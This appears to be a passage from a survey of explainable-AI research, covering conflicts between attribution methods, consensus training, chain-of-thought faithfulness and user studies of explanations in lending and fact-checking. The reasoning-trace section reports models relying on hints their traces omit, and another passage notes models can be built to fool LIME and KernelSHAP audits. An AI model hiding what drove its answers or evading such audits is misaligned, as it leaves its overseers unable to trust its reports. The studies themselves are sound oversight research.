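Two versions of the same method can also conflict. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements to mathematical choices that users rarely see, such as which case serves as the baseline and what it means for a feature to be absent. Suppose a model estimates risk from debt alone, with a base value of 20% and an estimate of 40% for one applicant, and everyone with that applicant's income has the same debt. One version of SHAP lets the missing features vary independently of the known ones, so it gives debt all 20 points and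 income none. Another version uses the known features to infer the missing ones. Income alone then implies the applicant's debt, and therefore the 40% estimate, so averaging over the two orders in which the features can be added gives each 10 points. A reviewer checking whether the model uses income needs the first version.

*GRANITE* (2026) defines disagreement as differences caused by such choices or by how a method handles interactions between features. It excludes comparisons between local and global explanations because they describe different things. Its method then looks for regions of the data where the explanations agree. A bank could use these regions to decide when one attribution chart is enough and when the choice of version needs explaining.

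Sarpong and Commey say that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct usually makes no sense, because the answer depends on the properties one wants. They also cite a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues as proof that disagreement is unavoidable, but the theorem limits what users can infer from certain scores and does not establish how often two methods will conflict. Not every conflict is about which properties one wants, since a method can also estimate its own scores badly or misrepresent the model.

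LIME and KernelSHAP usually rely on random sampling, which makes their estimates noisy. A new sample can change the order of features with similar scores. On COMPAS, Krishna and colleagues used 3,000 samples for LIME and all 128 combinations of the seven features for KernelSHAP, so noise probably explains little of the disagreement they found there. A bank that took fewer samples to save time might see more disagreement from noise.

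A method can also be unfaithful to the model in a particular case. Suppose LIME gives enquiries a weight close to zero, but the model's estimate drops sharply when the officer changes four enquiries to three. LIME's linear approximation is then wrong about that change, however many samples it used.

The right message for the reviewer depends on the cause:

| Cause | How a developer can recognise it | What to tell the reviewer |
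|---|---|---|
| Different questions or settings | Each result stays the same on repeated runs, and the methods' definitions differ | What each score measures and which one suits the decision |
| Estimation noise | The order changes when the method takes a new random sample | The range of each score, or that the features are effectively tied |
| Unfaithful explanation | The model's outputs on altered inputs contradict it | That the explanation is unreliable for this case, with the tested what-if result in its place |

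One disagreement may have several causes, so a developer would need to run all of these checks. Krishna and colleagues did not test messages like these on reviewers.

### Combining explanations or displaying the conflict

*Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) proposes two remedies for conflicting explanations: aggregating them, and calculating a local robustness score to indicate whether to trust an explanation. An explanation method is robust if it gives similar explanations for similar inputs.

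Averaging can reduce noise, so the average of ten LIME runs should be steadier than any one of them. It works badly when the methods measure different things. In the example of debt and enquiries, the slopes were 3 and 1 and the contributions were 3 and 5, so both features average 3. The officer would see a tie that neither method found and that doesn't correspond to anything in the model. A method can also get a high robustness score and still be wrong, because it can make the same mistake about every similar applicant.

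The alternative is to keep the explanations separate and help people examine the differences. *XALIGN* (2026) presents a visual tool for comparing rules and attributions generated from the same model, and treats their disagreement as a way to learn how the model behaves. This suits a model auditor who has time to investigate, but a loan officer with a queue of applications would probably do better with a short statement of why the explanations differ.

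### Training a model so that explanations agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, change the model instead. Ordinary training adjusts a model to reduce its prediction errors. Their method, which they call PEAR, adds a penalty for disagreement between two attribution methods:

loss = (1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × disagreement

The developer chooses λ, between 0 and 1, to set the weight given to agreement. The penalty covers both the scores and their order, because either can match while the other does not. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained small neural networks on three tabular datasets, using plain gradients and Integrated Gradients as the two explanation methods.

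On California housing data, pairwise rank agreement between the two methods rose from 87% to 96% on new cases. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which had played no part in training, also rose, from 56% to 79%. The models lost some accuracy (less than two percentage points in an electricity data example) but remained more accurate than a linear model.

Agreement between explanation methods is not, on its own, evidence that they are faithful to the model. For example, two methods that ignored the model and listed its features alphabetically would agree perfectly. Real methods can also share a weakness. LIME and KernelSHAP both use altered inputs, so someone could mislead both by building a model that gives innocuous outputs on those inputs. Krishna and colleagues cite work by Slack and others showing that the two methods are vulnerable to attack.

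Schwarzschild and colleagues checked whether their training had made the explanations meaningless. They added random features with no predictive value and counted how often one appeared among the five ranked most important. For LIME on the electricity data, this happened 11.8% of the time after ordinary training and 9.1% after consensus training, compared with over 98% if the ranking had been random. So the explanations still separated useful features from useless ones. The test does not show that the explanations ranked the useful features correctly, and the researchers had no true ranking to compare them with. They also left open whether people would make better judgements about the retrained models.

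Consensus training doesn't help a reviewer who has to work with a finished model. A bank that uses it to train its own model should explain the new model's behaviour again, because explanations of the old one may no longer apply.

### Correcting a model with several methods

Using several explanation methods can help when repairing a model. In explanatory interactive learning (XIL), a person marks where an explanation shows the model relying on the wrong features, and further training penalises the model for using those features. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023) compared applying this feedback to one explanation method with applying it to several at once.

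The experiment used images of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square depended on the digit, so a model could learn to identify the digit from the square rather than from its shape. In the test images, the shades were random. A model with no correction scored 78.9% on the test, compared with 98.8% for one trained on images without the squares. The feedback for correcting the model came from masks marking the position of the squares.

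Correction through input gradients alone brought accuracy back to 98.8%, which looks like a complete repair. Friedrich and colleagues then calculated how much of the square each explanation method still highlighted as important:

| Method used for checking | No correction | Corrected through input gradients | Through input gradients and GradCAM | Through those two and influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
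| Input gradients | 23.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GradCAM | 38.7% | 13.3% | 3.1% | 3.5% |
| Integrated Gradients | 41.3% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| LIME | 59.8% | 32.1% | 29.6% | 27.9% |

GradCAM produces a heat map of the regions that mattered, and influence functions estimate how training examples affected an output. After the first correction, input gradients no longer highlighted the square, but GradCAM and LIME still did. Adding more methods to the training reduced most of these scores.

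The model corrected through all three methods reached 98.3% accuracy, slightly below the one corrected through input gradients alone. A model that still depended heavily on the squares should have done worse on images with random shades, so some of LIME's remaining 27.9% score may be LIME's own error. Friedrich and colleagues also question how reliable the explanation methods are because of the leftover scores. Model auditors can still learn from the experiment to check a repair with new test data and with a different explanation method from the one that guided it.

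### Highlights in text

Fact-checkers and other reviewers of text often get explanations in the form of highlighted words. Suppose a model compares the claim "the firm began in Berlin" with the evidence "its founders set up the business in the German capital". It could highlight single words (*tokens*) such as "Berlin", pairs of words such as "Berlin" and "capital", or pairs of longer phrases (*spans*) such as "began in Berlin" and "set up the business in the German capital". Pairs show which part of the claim the model connected with which part of the evidence.

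Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) compared these three forms in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*. They used two language models (BERT and BART), two tasks and three ways of calculating the scores, which made 12 comparisons. The tasks were checking claims against evidence (the FEVER dataset) and judging whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI). They adjusted the number of highlights so that the longer phrases would not score higher simply by covering more words.

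| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness: comprehensiveness | Remove the highlighted words and see whether the output changes | Tokens did best in 7 of 12 comparisons and token pairs in 5 |
| Faithfulness: sufficiency | Keep only the highlighted words and see whether the output stays the same | Span pairs did best in 7 of 12 comparisons and tokens in 3 |
| Agreement with human annotation | Compare the highlights with words that people marked as important | For BERT on FEVER, span pairs scored 67.0–72.2%, token pairs 66.9–70.5% and tokens 56.9–61.1% |
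| Simulatability | Train a second model to predict the first one's outputs, with and without highlights | Span pairs helped most in the majority of comparisons, by up to 7.9 points |
| Complexity | Measure how evenly importance spreads over the highlights (lower is simpler) | For BERT on FEVER, span pairs scored 2.22–2.90, tokens 2.22–2.76 and token pairs 3.07–3.15 |

Span pairs seem strongest overall, but they were the weakest on comprehensiveness, possibly because the longer phrases include words that were not necessary for the model's verdict. Single tokens might be better for a fact-checker who wants to know everything that affected the verdict, even though they look less like the words a person would pick.

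Some of the advantage of span pairs comes from their format. For BERT on FEVER, randomly chosen span pairs agreed with the human annotations 67.5% of the time, more than any of the real token highlights. In the simulatability tests, the largest gain was 8.3 points, from single tokens, in the same setting where span pairs gained 7.9. Those results also depend on how the highlights are presented. For BERT on SNLI, span pairs did best under all three scoring techniques when symbols marked the highlights within the text, but each form did best once when the highlights came after the text.

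Sun and colleagues use simulatability as a stand-in for usefulness to people, citing earlier work that found the two were correlated. However, predicting a model's verdict is a different task from spotting a wrong one. BERT and BART are also small by current standards, and the study covered only two tasks. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which includes this work, distinguishes between faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness. It concludes that no single form of explanation or evaluation measure is enough for every task. The thesis examines usefulness to people separately, in a fact-checking user study.

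### Whether reasoning traces reflect the computation

Several studies have found that a reasoning trace can leave out what produced the answer, although it seems to offer more than highlights do. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that when Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) put hints in questions for language models, the models often based their answers on the hints without mentioning them in the trace. Boppana and colleagues (2026) reported that reasoning can be "performative", meaning that a model keeps generating steps long after it has settled on its answer. However, Emmons and colleagues (2025) found that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the reasoning to perform well. A hard problem may therefore produce a more informative trace than an easy one.

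*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) examines whether models acknowledge the influence of reasoning that appears in their traces, and its title indicates that they do not. A reviewer who asks a model whether a particular reasoning step affected its recommendation should not take the reply as evidence.

Researchers usually test a reasoning trace by interfering with it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) says that if the answer hardly changes, the trace is weak evidence about the underlying computation. But there are several ways to interfere, and they may give different results. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six measures of faithfulness using a framework called FaithMATE.

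Four of the measures alter the trace by cutting it short, inserting a mistake, replacing it with meaningless symbols, or rewording its first part. If the trace is faithful, the answer should change after any of the first three alterations and stay the same after the rewording. The fifth measure uses Shapley values to check whether the same parts of the question influenced both the trace and the answer. Sun and colleagues call these five measures *contextual*. The sixth, a *parametric* measure, makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind each step and records whether the answer changes.

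Sun and colleagues tested whether the six measures capture the same property. They had each of three models generate several traces per question, scored the traces on one measure, trained the model to favour those that scored as most faithful, and then tested it on the other measures. If all six captured the same property, an improvement on one should carry over to the rest. The questions came from two multiple-choice sets, OpenBookQA (science) and LogiQA (logic).

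Training on a contextual measure improved the parametric one in 40 of 48 cases. Training on the parametric measure improved the contextual ones in 24 of 30 cases on the science questions and 23 of 25 on the logic questions. Training on one of the four measures that alter the trace improved another less reliably, in 45 of 72 cases for science and 51 of 72 for logic. These counts include improvements of any size, and random variation alone would produce an improvement about half the time. Two of the measures seemed to conflict. Training models to respond to inserted mistakes worsened their results on the rewording test in 8 of 12 cases, perhaps because it made them sensitive to any change in the text.

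The measures are therefore related but not interchangeable, and a supplier that advertises "faithful reasoning" needs to state which test its model passed. Sun and colleagues point out that the measures themselves can't be checked against a gold standard, because nobody knows the model's true reasoning. The largest model they tested had eight billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the much larger models that many reviewers use.

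Another approach compares the trace with the model's internal states. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) tracks how these states change from layer to layer as the trace progresses. On a set of questions called AQuA, the states followed broadly similar paths for faithful and unfaithful traces, but with systematic differences that depended on the stage of the reasoning. Such a test could add evidence that the text alone does not contain, but it needs access to the model's internals, which a bank that rents a model from a supplier may not have.

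*Measuring AI Reasoning* separates faithfulness from validity, because a trace can accurately reflect what the model relied on even when the reasoning is incorrect. The officer can test validity by checking the steps against the applicant's file, but this does not reveal an influence that the trace leaves out. If the applicant's postcode affected the recommendation but does not appear in the trace, the officer could find out only by changing the postcode and running the model again, several times if its answers vary.

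## Experiments with one explanation at a time: how results depend on task and user

Researchers test whether an explanation helps people decide by randomly assigning participants to groups, showing each group a different type of explanation (or none), and comparing the groups' decisions. Apart from chance, the groups should differ only in what they see. No single explanation method has proved best in these experiments. A method that improves decisions on one task often makes no difference on another, and people's opinion of an explanation is a poor guide to whether it helps them.

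### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) ran the same comparison on two tasks. In one, 782 participants predicted whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 participants predicted whether spruce or fir was the main type of tree in an area of forest. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they had more prior knowledge of the reoffending task.

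Each participant worked through 32 cases. The model was confident in some and not in others. For each case, participants made a prediction, saw the model's prediction, and then made a final one. The control group saw no explanation. The other four groups each saw either feature importance (how much the model relies on each feature in general), feature contribution (how much each feature contributed to the prediction in that case), nearest neighbours (similar cases) or a counterfactual.

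Wang and Yin tested whether each explanation improved people's understanding of the model, helped them notice when it was uncertain, and led them to trust it when it was right and not when it was wrong. *Are Explanations Helpful?* reports that feature contribution met more of these aims than the other types on the recidivism task. Counterfactuals, which supposedly resemble how people explain decisions to each other, did not seem to improve the match between trust and correctness. On the forest task, many of the explanations met none of the three aims. Wang and Yin later extended the work in *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. According to *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), feature contribution kept its advantage on the recidivism task whether the model was simple or complex.

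Prior knowledge could well explain the difference between the tasks. Someone with views about crime can judge whether several previous offences should raise the predicted risk, and may notice when an attribution chart looks wrong, but few people know whether a particular altitude should count towards a prediction of spruce.

But the evidence about knowledge is weaker than the evidence about explanations. Wang and Yin assigned the explanations at random, but the two tasks differed in subject, data and probably difficulty, as well as in how much people knew about them. The pilot participants also rated their own knowledge, and members of the public who feel familiar with crime don't have a probation officer's expertise. To isolate the effect of knowledge, an experiment would have to give the forest task to both ecologists and lay people.

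### Loan decisions

Cau and Spano's own experiment is closer to a loan officer's work. Their 288 participants accepted or rejected eight loan requests under one of six conditions: no AI, AI without an explanation, or AI with similar cases, a feature attribution, a rule or a counterfactual. The first two are controls that make it possible to separate the benefit of the explanation from the benefit of the prediction. This separation is necessary because, in the experiments in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021), participants tended to decide more accurately when they saw an AI prediction, but adding an explanation had no clear effect. The strongest predictor of their accuracy was the accuracy of the AI.

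In the loan experiment, participants were no more accurate with feature attribution than with the other kinds of AI assistance. Counterfactuals did better, although participants found them harder to understand. When the AI was right, participants who saw counterfactuals relied on it more and reported less mental effort. Cau and Spano say in their abstract that counterfactuals improved overall accuracy, but elsewhere they call this only a potential improvement. Since the benefit appeared when the AI's recommendations were correct, a bank has little reason to expect counterfactuals to help its officers catch the model's mistakes.

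This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the one on recidivism. The two experiments measured different outcomes, and participants who accept more correct recommendations become more accurate even if they still accept every wrong one.

Participants also relied on the AI more and made less mental effort when its stated confidence was high. A bank that displays confidence scores needs to check that they match how often the model is right, because officers will probably look less closely at cases with high scores.

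### Similar cases

Several earlier experiments favoured example-based explanations. *Nearest-neighbor is more useful than feature attribution in improving human accuracy* draws the conclusion in its title from an experiment in which 320 lay users and 11 experts classified photographs, including photographs of dog breeds. An exploratory analysis in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that feature-based explanations led people to follow wrong predictions and did not improve their decisions over working alone. With example-based explanations, people accepted fewer wrong predictions, and the person and the AI together did better than either separately.

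*Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* tested three types of explanation on people deciding which mushrooms to pick, a task where a mistake could be fatal in real life. Its 501 participants saw GradCAM heat maps, similar mushrooms, or the visual concepts that parts of the network had learned to detect. Showing similar mushrooms improved decisions the most overall, but the effects varied from one mushroom to another. All three types seemed to work best when they happened to reveal a reason to doubt a wrong classification or trust a right one. The same method may expose one error and make another look convincing, and an average over many cases can hide this variation.

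Showing similar cases has also led people to follow wrong AI advice more often. Cau and Spano describe an earlier stock-trading experiment in which participants saw example-based, feature-based or rule-based explanations. When the AI was highly confident but wrong, participants followed it more often with examples than with features or rules. In the later loan experiment, counterfactuals, rather than similar cases, stood out for accuracy.

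One possible reason is how easily people can compare the cases. People can see from two photographs that the mushrooms have different stems. Two loan applicants or two days of stock prices may match on most of the figures shown but differ in something the table leaves out. If the retrieved cases all have the outcome the model predicted, as is common, they will also look like independent support for the prediction.

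### What people read into an explanation

People can also misunderstand an accurate explanation. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, gave 200 participants four types of explanation: a model's architecture, a picture of its decision boundary, a counterfactual and feature importance. The models were a logistic regression and a decision tree, which are simple enough to explain faithfully, so any misunderstanding came from the participants.

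For each explanation, participants judged one statement about information it contained and one about information it did not. For an attribution chart about a refused loan, for example, the first statement might be that income contributed more than recent credit enquiries, and the second that a slightly higher income would reduce the estimated risk.

With all four types, participants found it easier to recognise what an explanation contained than what it left out. They understood feature importance and the decision boundary better than counterfactuals and model architecture, but they also over-interpreted those first two more. On the statements about missing information, participants who misread the explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits.

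Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, had found a similar problem with SHAP. They observed 40 non-technical people and studied another 107 online to learn how people form an idea of a model's overall behaviour from explanations of single outputs. Participants felt they understood the model less well after the researchers examined their understanding. A bank training its loan officers should therefore test them on what a chart does and does not show, because asking whether they understand it would overstate their understanding.

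These two studies measured comprehension, so they do not show how many wrong decisions the misreadings would cause. Participants in the loan experiment found counterfactuals less understandable, but counterfactuals were associated with better decisions. A designer who chose explanations by how easy people find them would probably pick attribution charts, and officers might then confidently draw unsupported conclusions from them.

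### Explanations and other kinds of support

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, compared two types of explanation with four other ways of supporting a decision. Their 108 participants answered 20 questions about planning meals for people with diabetes. They answered each question alone, then with the AI's suggestion, and then with the suggestion and one of six forms of support. Each form had 18 participants:

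- a written explanation
- a visual explanation of what the AI paid attention to
- the AI's confidence alongside the participant's own
- a prompt for participants to enter their own confidence
- questions from the AI about its suggestion
- a chart of the AI's and the participant's past performance

Chen and colleagues counted how often participants changed their answers after the AI's suggestion, across all six groups:

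| | Participant right at first | Participant wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (1,674 answers) | 62 of 1,193 changed to wrong | 200 of 481 changed to right |
| AI wrong (486 answers) | 94 of 203 changed to wrong | 19 of 283 changed to right |

Participants' accuracy rose from 64.6% to 67.5%, still well below the AI's 77.5%. They evidently could not tell good advice from bad, since they switched to the AI's answer in 46% of cases where they had been right and the AI was wrong, and in 42% of cases where they had been wrong and the AI was right.

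It is less clear which form of support helped, because the paper contradicts itself. According to the abstract, confidence levels, written explanations and performance charts improved accuracy. According to the results section, visual explanations and confidence levels did, but the same section also lists visual explanations among the forms with no significant benefit and describes the performance chart as borderline (p = 0.092). Showing confidence levels is the only form of support reported as helpful in both places (p = 0.004). The researchers also tested each group separately, and if one group of 18 improves significantly while another does not, the difference between them may still be due to chance.

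Participants who saw visual explanations rated the system as more reliable afterwards (the average rose from 5.28 to 6.00, p = 0.005), but their engagement with the decision, a behavioural measure, did not increase significantly (p = 0.776). Their reported trust fell slightly, but the drop could easily be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues also calculated how much information participants had to process with each form of support. The AI's confidence and the performance chart tied for the lowest load, at 0.602, compared with 1.965 for the AI's questions. One of the two low-load forms clearly improved accuracy, but the other did so marginally at best, so keeping a display simple does not seem to be enough.

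### Fact-checking with the evidence available

Reviewers can often consult material besides the AI's explanation, such as a source document or an applicant's file. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which every participant could do this. The experiment is the fact-checking study in Sun's doctoral thesis.

The researchers took eight claims from professional fact-checking websites, with two evidence documents for each. A language model with 14 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, judged whether each claim was true and gave a certainty score. They selected the claims so that half of the verdicts were correct and half wrong, and so that certainty was sometimes above 50% and sometimes below. The 208 participants, recruited online, were not professional fact-checkers. Each saw all eight claims in random order, with one of three types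 of explanation:

- *Verdict explanation* (69 participants): why the model judged the claim true or false, with references to the evidence.
- *Uncertainty explanation* (70 participants): which passages agreed or conflicted, and how this raised or lowered the model's certainty.
- *No explanation* (69 participants): a sentence repeating the verdict and the certainty score.

One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart and never generate as much energy as it took to build. The model classified this as false, with 31% certainty. The verdict explanation pointed out that the claim misrepresented a quotation, which went on to say that a windmill on a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less. The uncertainty explanation cited a headline denying that a professor had said this, which increased the model's certainty that the claim was false. It then cited a phrase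 from the same headline as agreeing with the claim, which reduced the certainty. This example shows why some participants who saw uncertainty explanations found them contradictory.

For each claim, participants could open the evidence by clicking on boxes on the same screen. They had five minutes to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. An earlier version asked whether the claim was true, but people in a small trial tended to read the evidence and ignore the AI, so the researchers changed the question to draw attention back to the AI's output.

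| | Uncertainty explanation | Verdict explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was correct | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Used the AI's verdict when certainty was high | 57.9% | 65.6% | 64.5% |
| Used the AI's verdict when certainty was low | 45.7% | 50.0% | 43.8% |
| Participants who opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |
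| Helpfulness of the explanation (1–5) | 3.80 | 3.88 | 3.32 |

Participants used correct verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones. Correctness had a large effect, with a partial eta squared of 0.50, compared with 0.21 for certainty. Partial eta squared measures how much of the variation a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside. The type of explanation had no significant effect on whether participants used the verdict (p = 0.164), and it did not change how they responded to correctness or certainty.

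Participants who saw verdict explanations used both correct and wrong verdicts slightly more often, and those who saw uncertainty explanations used both slightly less often. These differences nearly cancel out if using a correct verdict and declining a wrong one both count as good decisions. The three groups then made 69.6%, 68.3% and 68.7% good decisions, in the order of the table. A small benefit is still possible, because Warren and colleagues chose their sample size to detect medium-sized effects.

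Both groups with a written explanation nevertheless found it more helpful than the control group found its repeated verdict. As in the diabetes study, the higher ratings did not come with better decisions.

### How evidence can hide differences between explanations

All participants could read the documents on which the model had based its verdict, and those without an explanation read more of them. In the control group, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups, a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations. The control group apparently made up for the missing explanation by reading the documents.

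Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI gives 100 wrong verdicts. Reading the evidence exposes 64 of them, and an explanation exposes 30 of those 64. Reviewers who have read the evidence will catch 64 errors with or without the explanation, so an experiment would find that the explanation has no effect. If the researchers removed the evidence, reviewers would catch 30 errors with the same explanation and none without it.

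The explanations in the fact-checking experiment probably overlapped with the evidence in this way, because they quoted or summarised it. They may have saved participants some reading, since the groups that saw them opened fewer documents and decided about equally well. That could help a fact-checker with a long queue, even if accuracy does not improve.

Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence let participants evaluate the AI successfully regardless of the explanation. This is plausible because participants said they had used the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source, and the explanation in 51.8%. But the experiment had no group without evidence, so the researchers could only infer the effect of access. Measuring it would require testing each type of explanation both with and without the evidence.

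Convenience probably also contributed. Almost all participants opened at least some of the evidence, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. Warren and colleagues note that in earlier studies with links to outside websites, only 10–28% of people clicked them. The evidence could also mislead. The researchers had removed the sources' names, and some participants guessed at the sources' reliability from the writing, treating passages with statistics as more credible.

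Participants who reported more trust in the AI tended to use explanations more (r = 0.26) and evidence less (r = −0.29). Both correlations are weak, and the causation could run in either direction. The paper also reports that people who trusted the AI more used its verdicts more often (r = 0.425), but it gives a negative correlation within each of the three groups. Since the groups did not differ in trust, the two results can hardly both be right.

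This may not apply to reviewers whose evidence leaves the answer uncertain. A fact-checker who reads the full quotation about windmills can see that the claim left part of it out. A loan officer can read an applicant's whole file and still not know whether the applicant will repay, so the officer may have more to gain from an explanation than the fact-checkers did.

### Whether people read explanations at all

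An experiment can also find no difference between explanations because participants did not read them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to study how the presentation of an explanation affects trust, but found this problem in their data.

Participants predicted whether university students in Portugal would graduate or drop out, on the understanding that struggling students would get extra help. For each of 15 students, they saw a table of grades and background information, made a first prediction, saw the AI's suggestion and made a final prediction. The AI was right about 11 of the 15. The analysis included 283 people: 72 with no explanation, 74 with highlights in the table, 74 with a written explanation and 63 with a bar chart. All three explanations showed how important each feature was to the AI's suggestion for that student.

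In the second round of the study, which tested the written explanation and the bar chart, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one explanation. It told participants to choose the wrong answer to show that they were paying attention. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction or did not follow it. Across the study, in 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation, enough time to read perhaps 20 words.

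The 87% figure probably exaggerates how little people read. The hidden instruction came with the easiest case of the set, where every participant had already made the right choice and the AI agreed, so they had little reason to look further. Still, the figure shows that most participants did not read every explanation in detail.

A statistical model of the time participants spent on their final choice helps to show when they looked at the explanations. Participants took 1.9 times as long with highlights, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with a written explanation as people who had no explanation, so many of them did look. The highlights came from an earlier round with a simulated AI, which may account for part of the difference. When the AI agreed with a participant's first choice, the time fell by 46%.

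This last result is a concern for human oversight. If a loan officer has already decided to refuse an applicant and the model also recommends refusal, the officer is likely to spend the least time on the explanation. If both are wrong, nobody else may be checking. Asking reviewers for a decision before showing them the advice lets researchers detect this behaviour, but does not by itself prevent it.

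Participants were right 65.5% of the time before seeing the AI's suggestion and 72.3% afterwards, close to the AI's own 73%. The improvement is statistically significant, but the figures include people who saw no explanation, so they do not show that explanations caused it. Final choices made in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds, perhaps because difficult cases take longer. Spillner and colleagues suggest that participants could often get something useful from the display at a glance.

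A result of "no effect" can have at least two causes. The explanation may contain nothing that improves the decision, or it may contain something useful that few people read. Experimenters can distinguish these by recording how long people look at the explanation and asking them questions about its content.

### Separating the person, the setting and the explanation

Many discussions of these mixed results conclude that the best explanation depends on the user. Ma's survey starts from the premise that an explanation's effect depends on the recipient's knowledge, role, needs and goals. The experiments support this idea less firmly than one might expect, partly because they often change several things at once.

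Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, tried to separate the factors. They wrote scenarios in which an AI system makes a decision about someone, for example by refusing a loan to Jane, a 67-year-old retiree who wants to renovate her home. Other scenarios concerned medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and film recommendations. Lay participants rated six strategies for explaining such decisions:

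- a complete list of the causes
- a counterfactual
- a comparison with someone who got the opposite result
- a comparison with the person's own past, when the result was different
- a brief account of a similar person with the same result
- a thorough account of a similar person with the same result

The framework behind the study distinguishes three sources of variation: the person, the setting and the explanation itself. Two people may rate the same explanation of Jane's refusal differently because they differ in, for example, age, education or style of making decisions. One person may want more detail about a diagnosis than about a film. The same person may also prefer the counterfactual to the complete list as an explanation of the same decision. These sources can combine, so that a type of explanation suits only one group of people in one setting.

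Ahn and colleagues found that the contrastive strategies, which much of the literature regards as natural for people, were not generally the most preferred or the easiest to understand. Their value varied with the person, the setting, and how much mental effort the explanation required. But participants imagined themselves as the subjects of decisions, whereas a reviewer has to judge whether a decision is right. Participants also gave only ratings, and Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, found that people's ratings did not predict how well they performed on the same decision-making tasks.

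Studies that measured decisions have found less evidence of differences between people. Cau and Spano divided the participants in their loan study by need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. People with high and low scores did not differ significantly in accuracy or mental effort. Both groups gave most weight to the applicant's details, then to the explanation, and least to the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, neither experience with AI nor self-rated knowledge of the subject had a detectable effect on how long people considered the AI's suggestion.

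Whether such differences appear may depend on how the explanations are presented. Cau and Spano describe two studies of music recommendation by Millecamp and others. In the earlier one, users had to open the explanations themselves. Seeing them raised the confidence of people with a low need for cognition and lowered that of people with a high one. The later study always showed the explanations and found no effect of need for cognition on how people perceived them.

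Experimenters can randomly assign explanations, but not expertise or personality. A loan officer with 20 years of experience differs from a new colleague in many ways besides knowledge of lending. The table below therefore separates factors that changed a result from those that researchers have so far only assumed to affect decisions. It also includes the AI's stated confidence, which had one of the most consistent effects.

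| Factor | Evidence | Did it change a result? |
|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | Wang and Yin found different effects on a familiar and an unfamiliar task. Self-rated knowledge did not affect the time people took in the experiment by Spillner and colleagues | Probably, but the tasks differed in other ways |
| AI expertise | No detectable effect on the time people took (Spillner and colleagues) | No; its effect on decisions is an assumption |
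| Stakes | Ratings varied between scenarios (Ahn and colleagues), but no experiment here changed the stakes and kept the task the same | Only assumed for decisions |
| Time | Longer consideration did not go with higher accuracy (Spillner and colleagues). All participants had the same limit in the experiment by Warren and colleagues | Only assumed, since nobody varied the time available |
| Access to evidence | People without an explanation opened more documents (Warren and colleagues), but everyone had access | Likely, but inferred |
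| The AI's stated confidence | People followed the AI more when it was high, in both fact-checking (Warren and colleagues) and lending (Cau and Spano) | Yes |

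## Experiments with several explanations: dashboards, combined displays and conversation

A designer who cannot predict which explanation will help a reviewer could provide several and let the reviewer choose. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this approach on loan decisions. People with access to five explanation methods followed the AI more often than people with none, whether it was right or wrong, and their decisions were not significantly more accurate.

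### A loan experiment with five methods

The 306 participants came from an online recruitment platform, and most had no background in machine learning. Each judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, using a profile of 11 features such as income, loan amount and credit history. For each applicant, participants made a first decision alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision. The AI was right about seven of the ten. Participants earned a small bonus for every correct decision.

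Everyone saw the recommendations, but the explanations differed between the five groups:

- *No explanation* (61 people).
- *Dashboard* (61 people): five tabs held a partial dependence plot, SHAP scores, a counterfactual, a what-if tool and a path through a decision tree. Participants could open one tab at a time.
- *Scripted conversation* (62 people): a chatbot offered the same five methods through buttons and menus.
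- *Evaluative conversation* (61 people): the chatbot also compared the explanations with the three features that the participant had named as most important to the first decision. He and colleagues based this version on Miller's evaluative AI, although participants still saw a recommendation, which Miller would leave out.
- *GPT-4 agent* (61 people): participants typed questions, and the language model GPT-4 chose among the five methods and put the results into prose.

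The AI was an XGBoost model, which adds up the results of many decision trees, so a single path through one tree could only approximate its calculation. The other four methods worked on the model's outputs or scores.

### Measuring reliance

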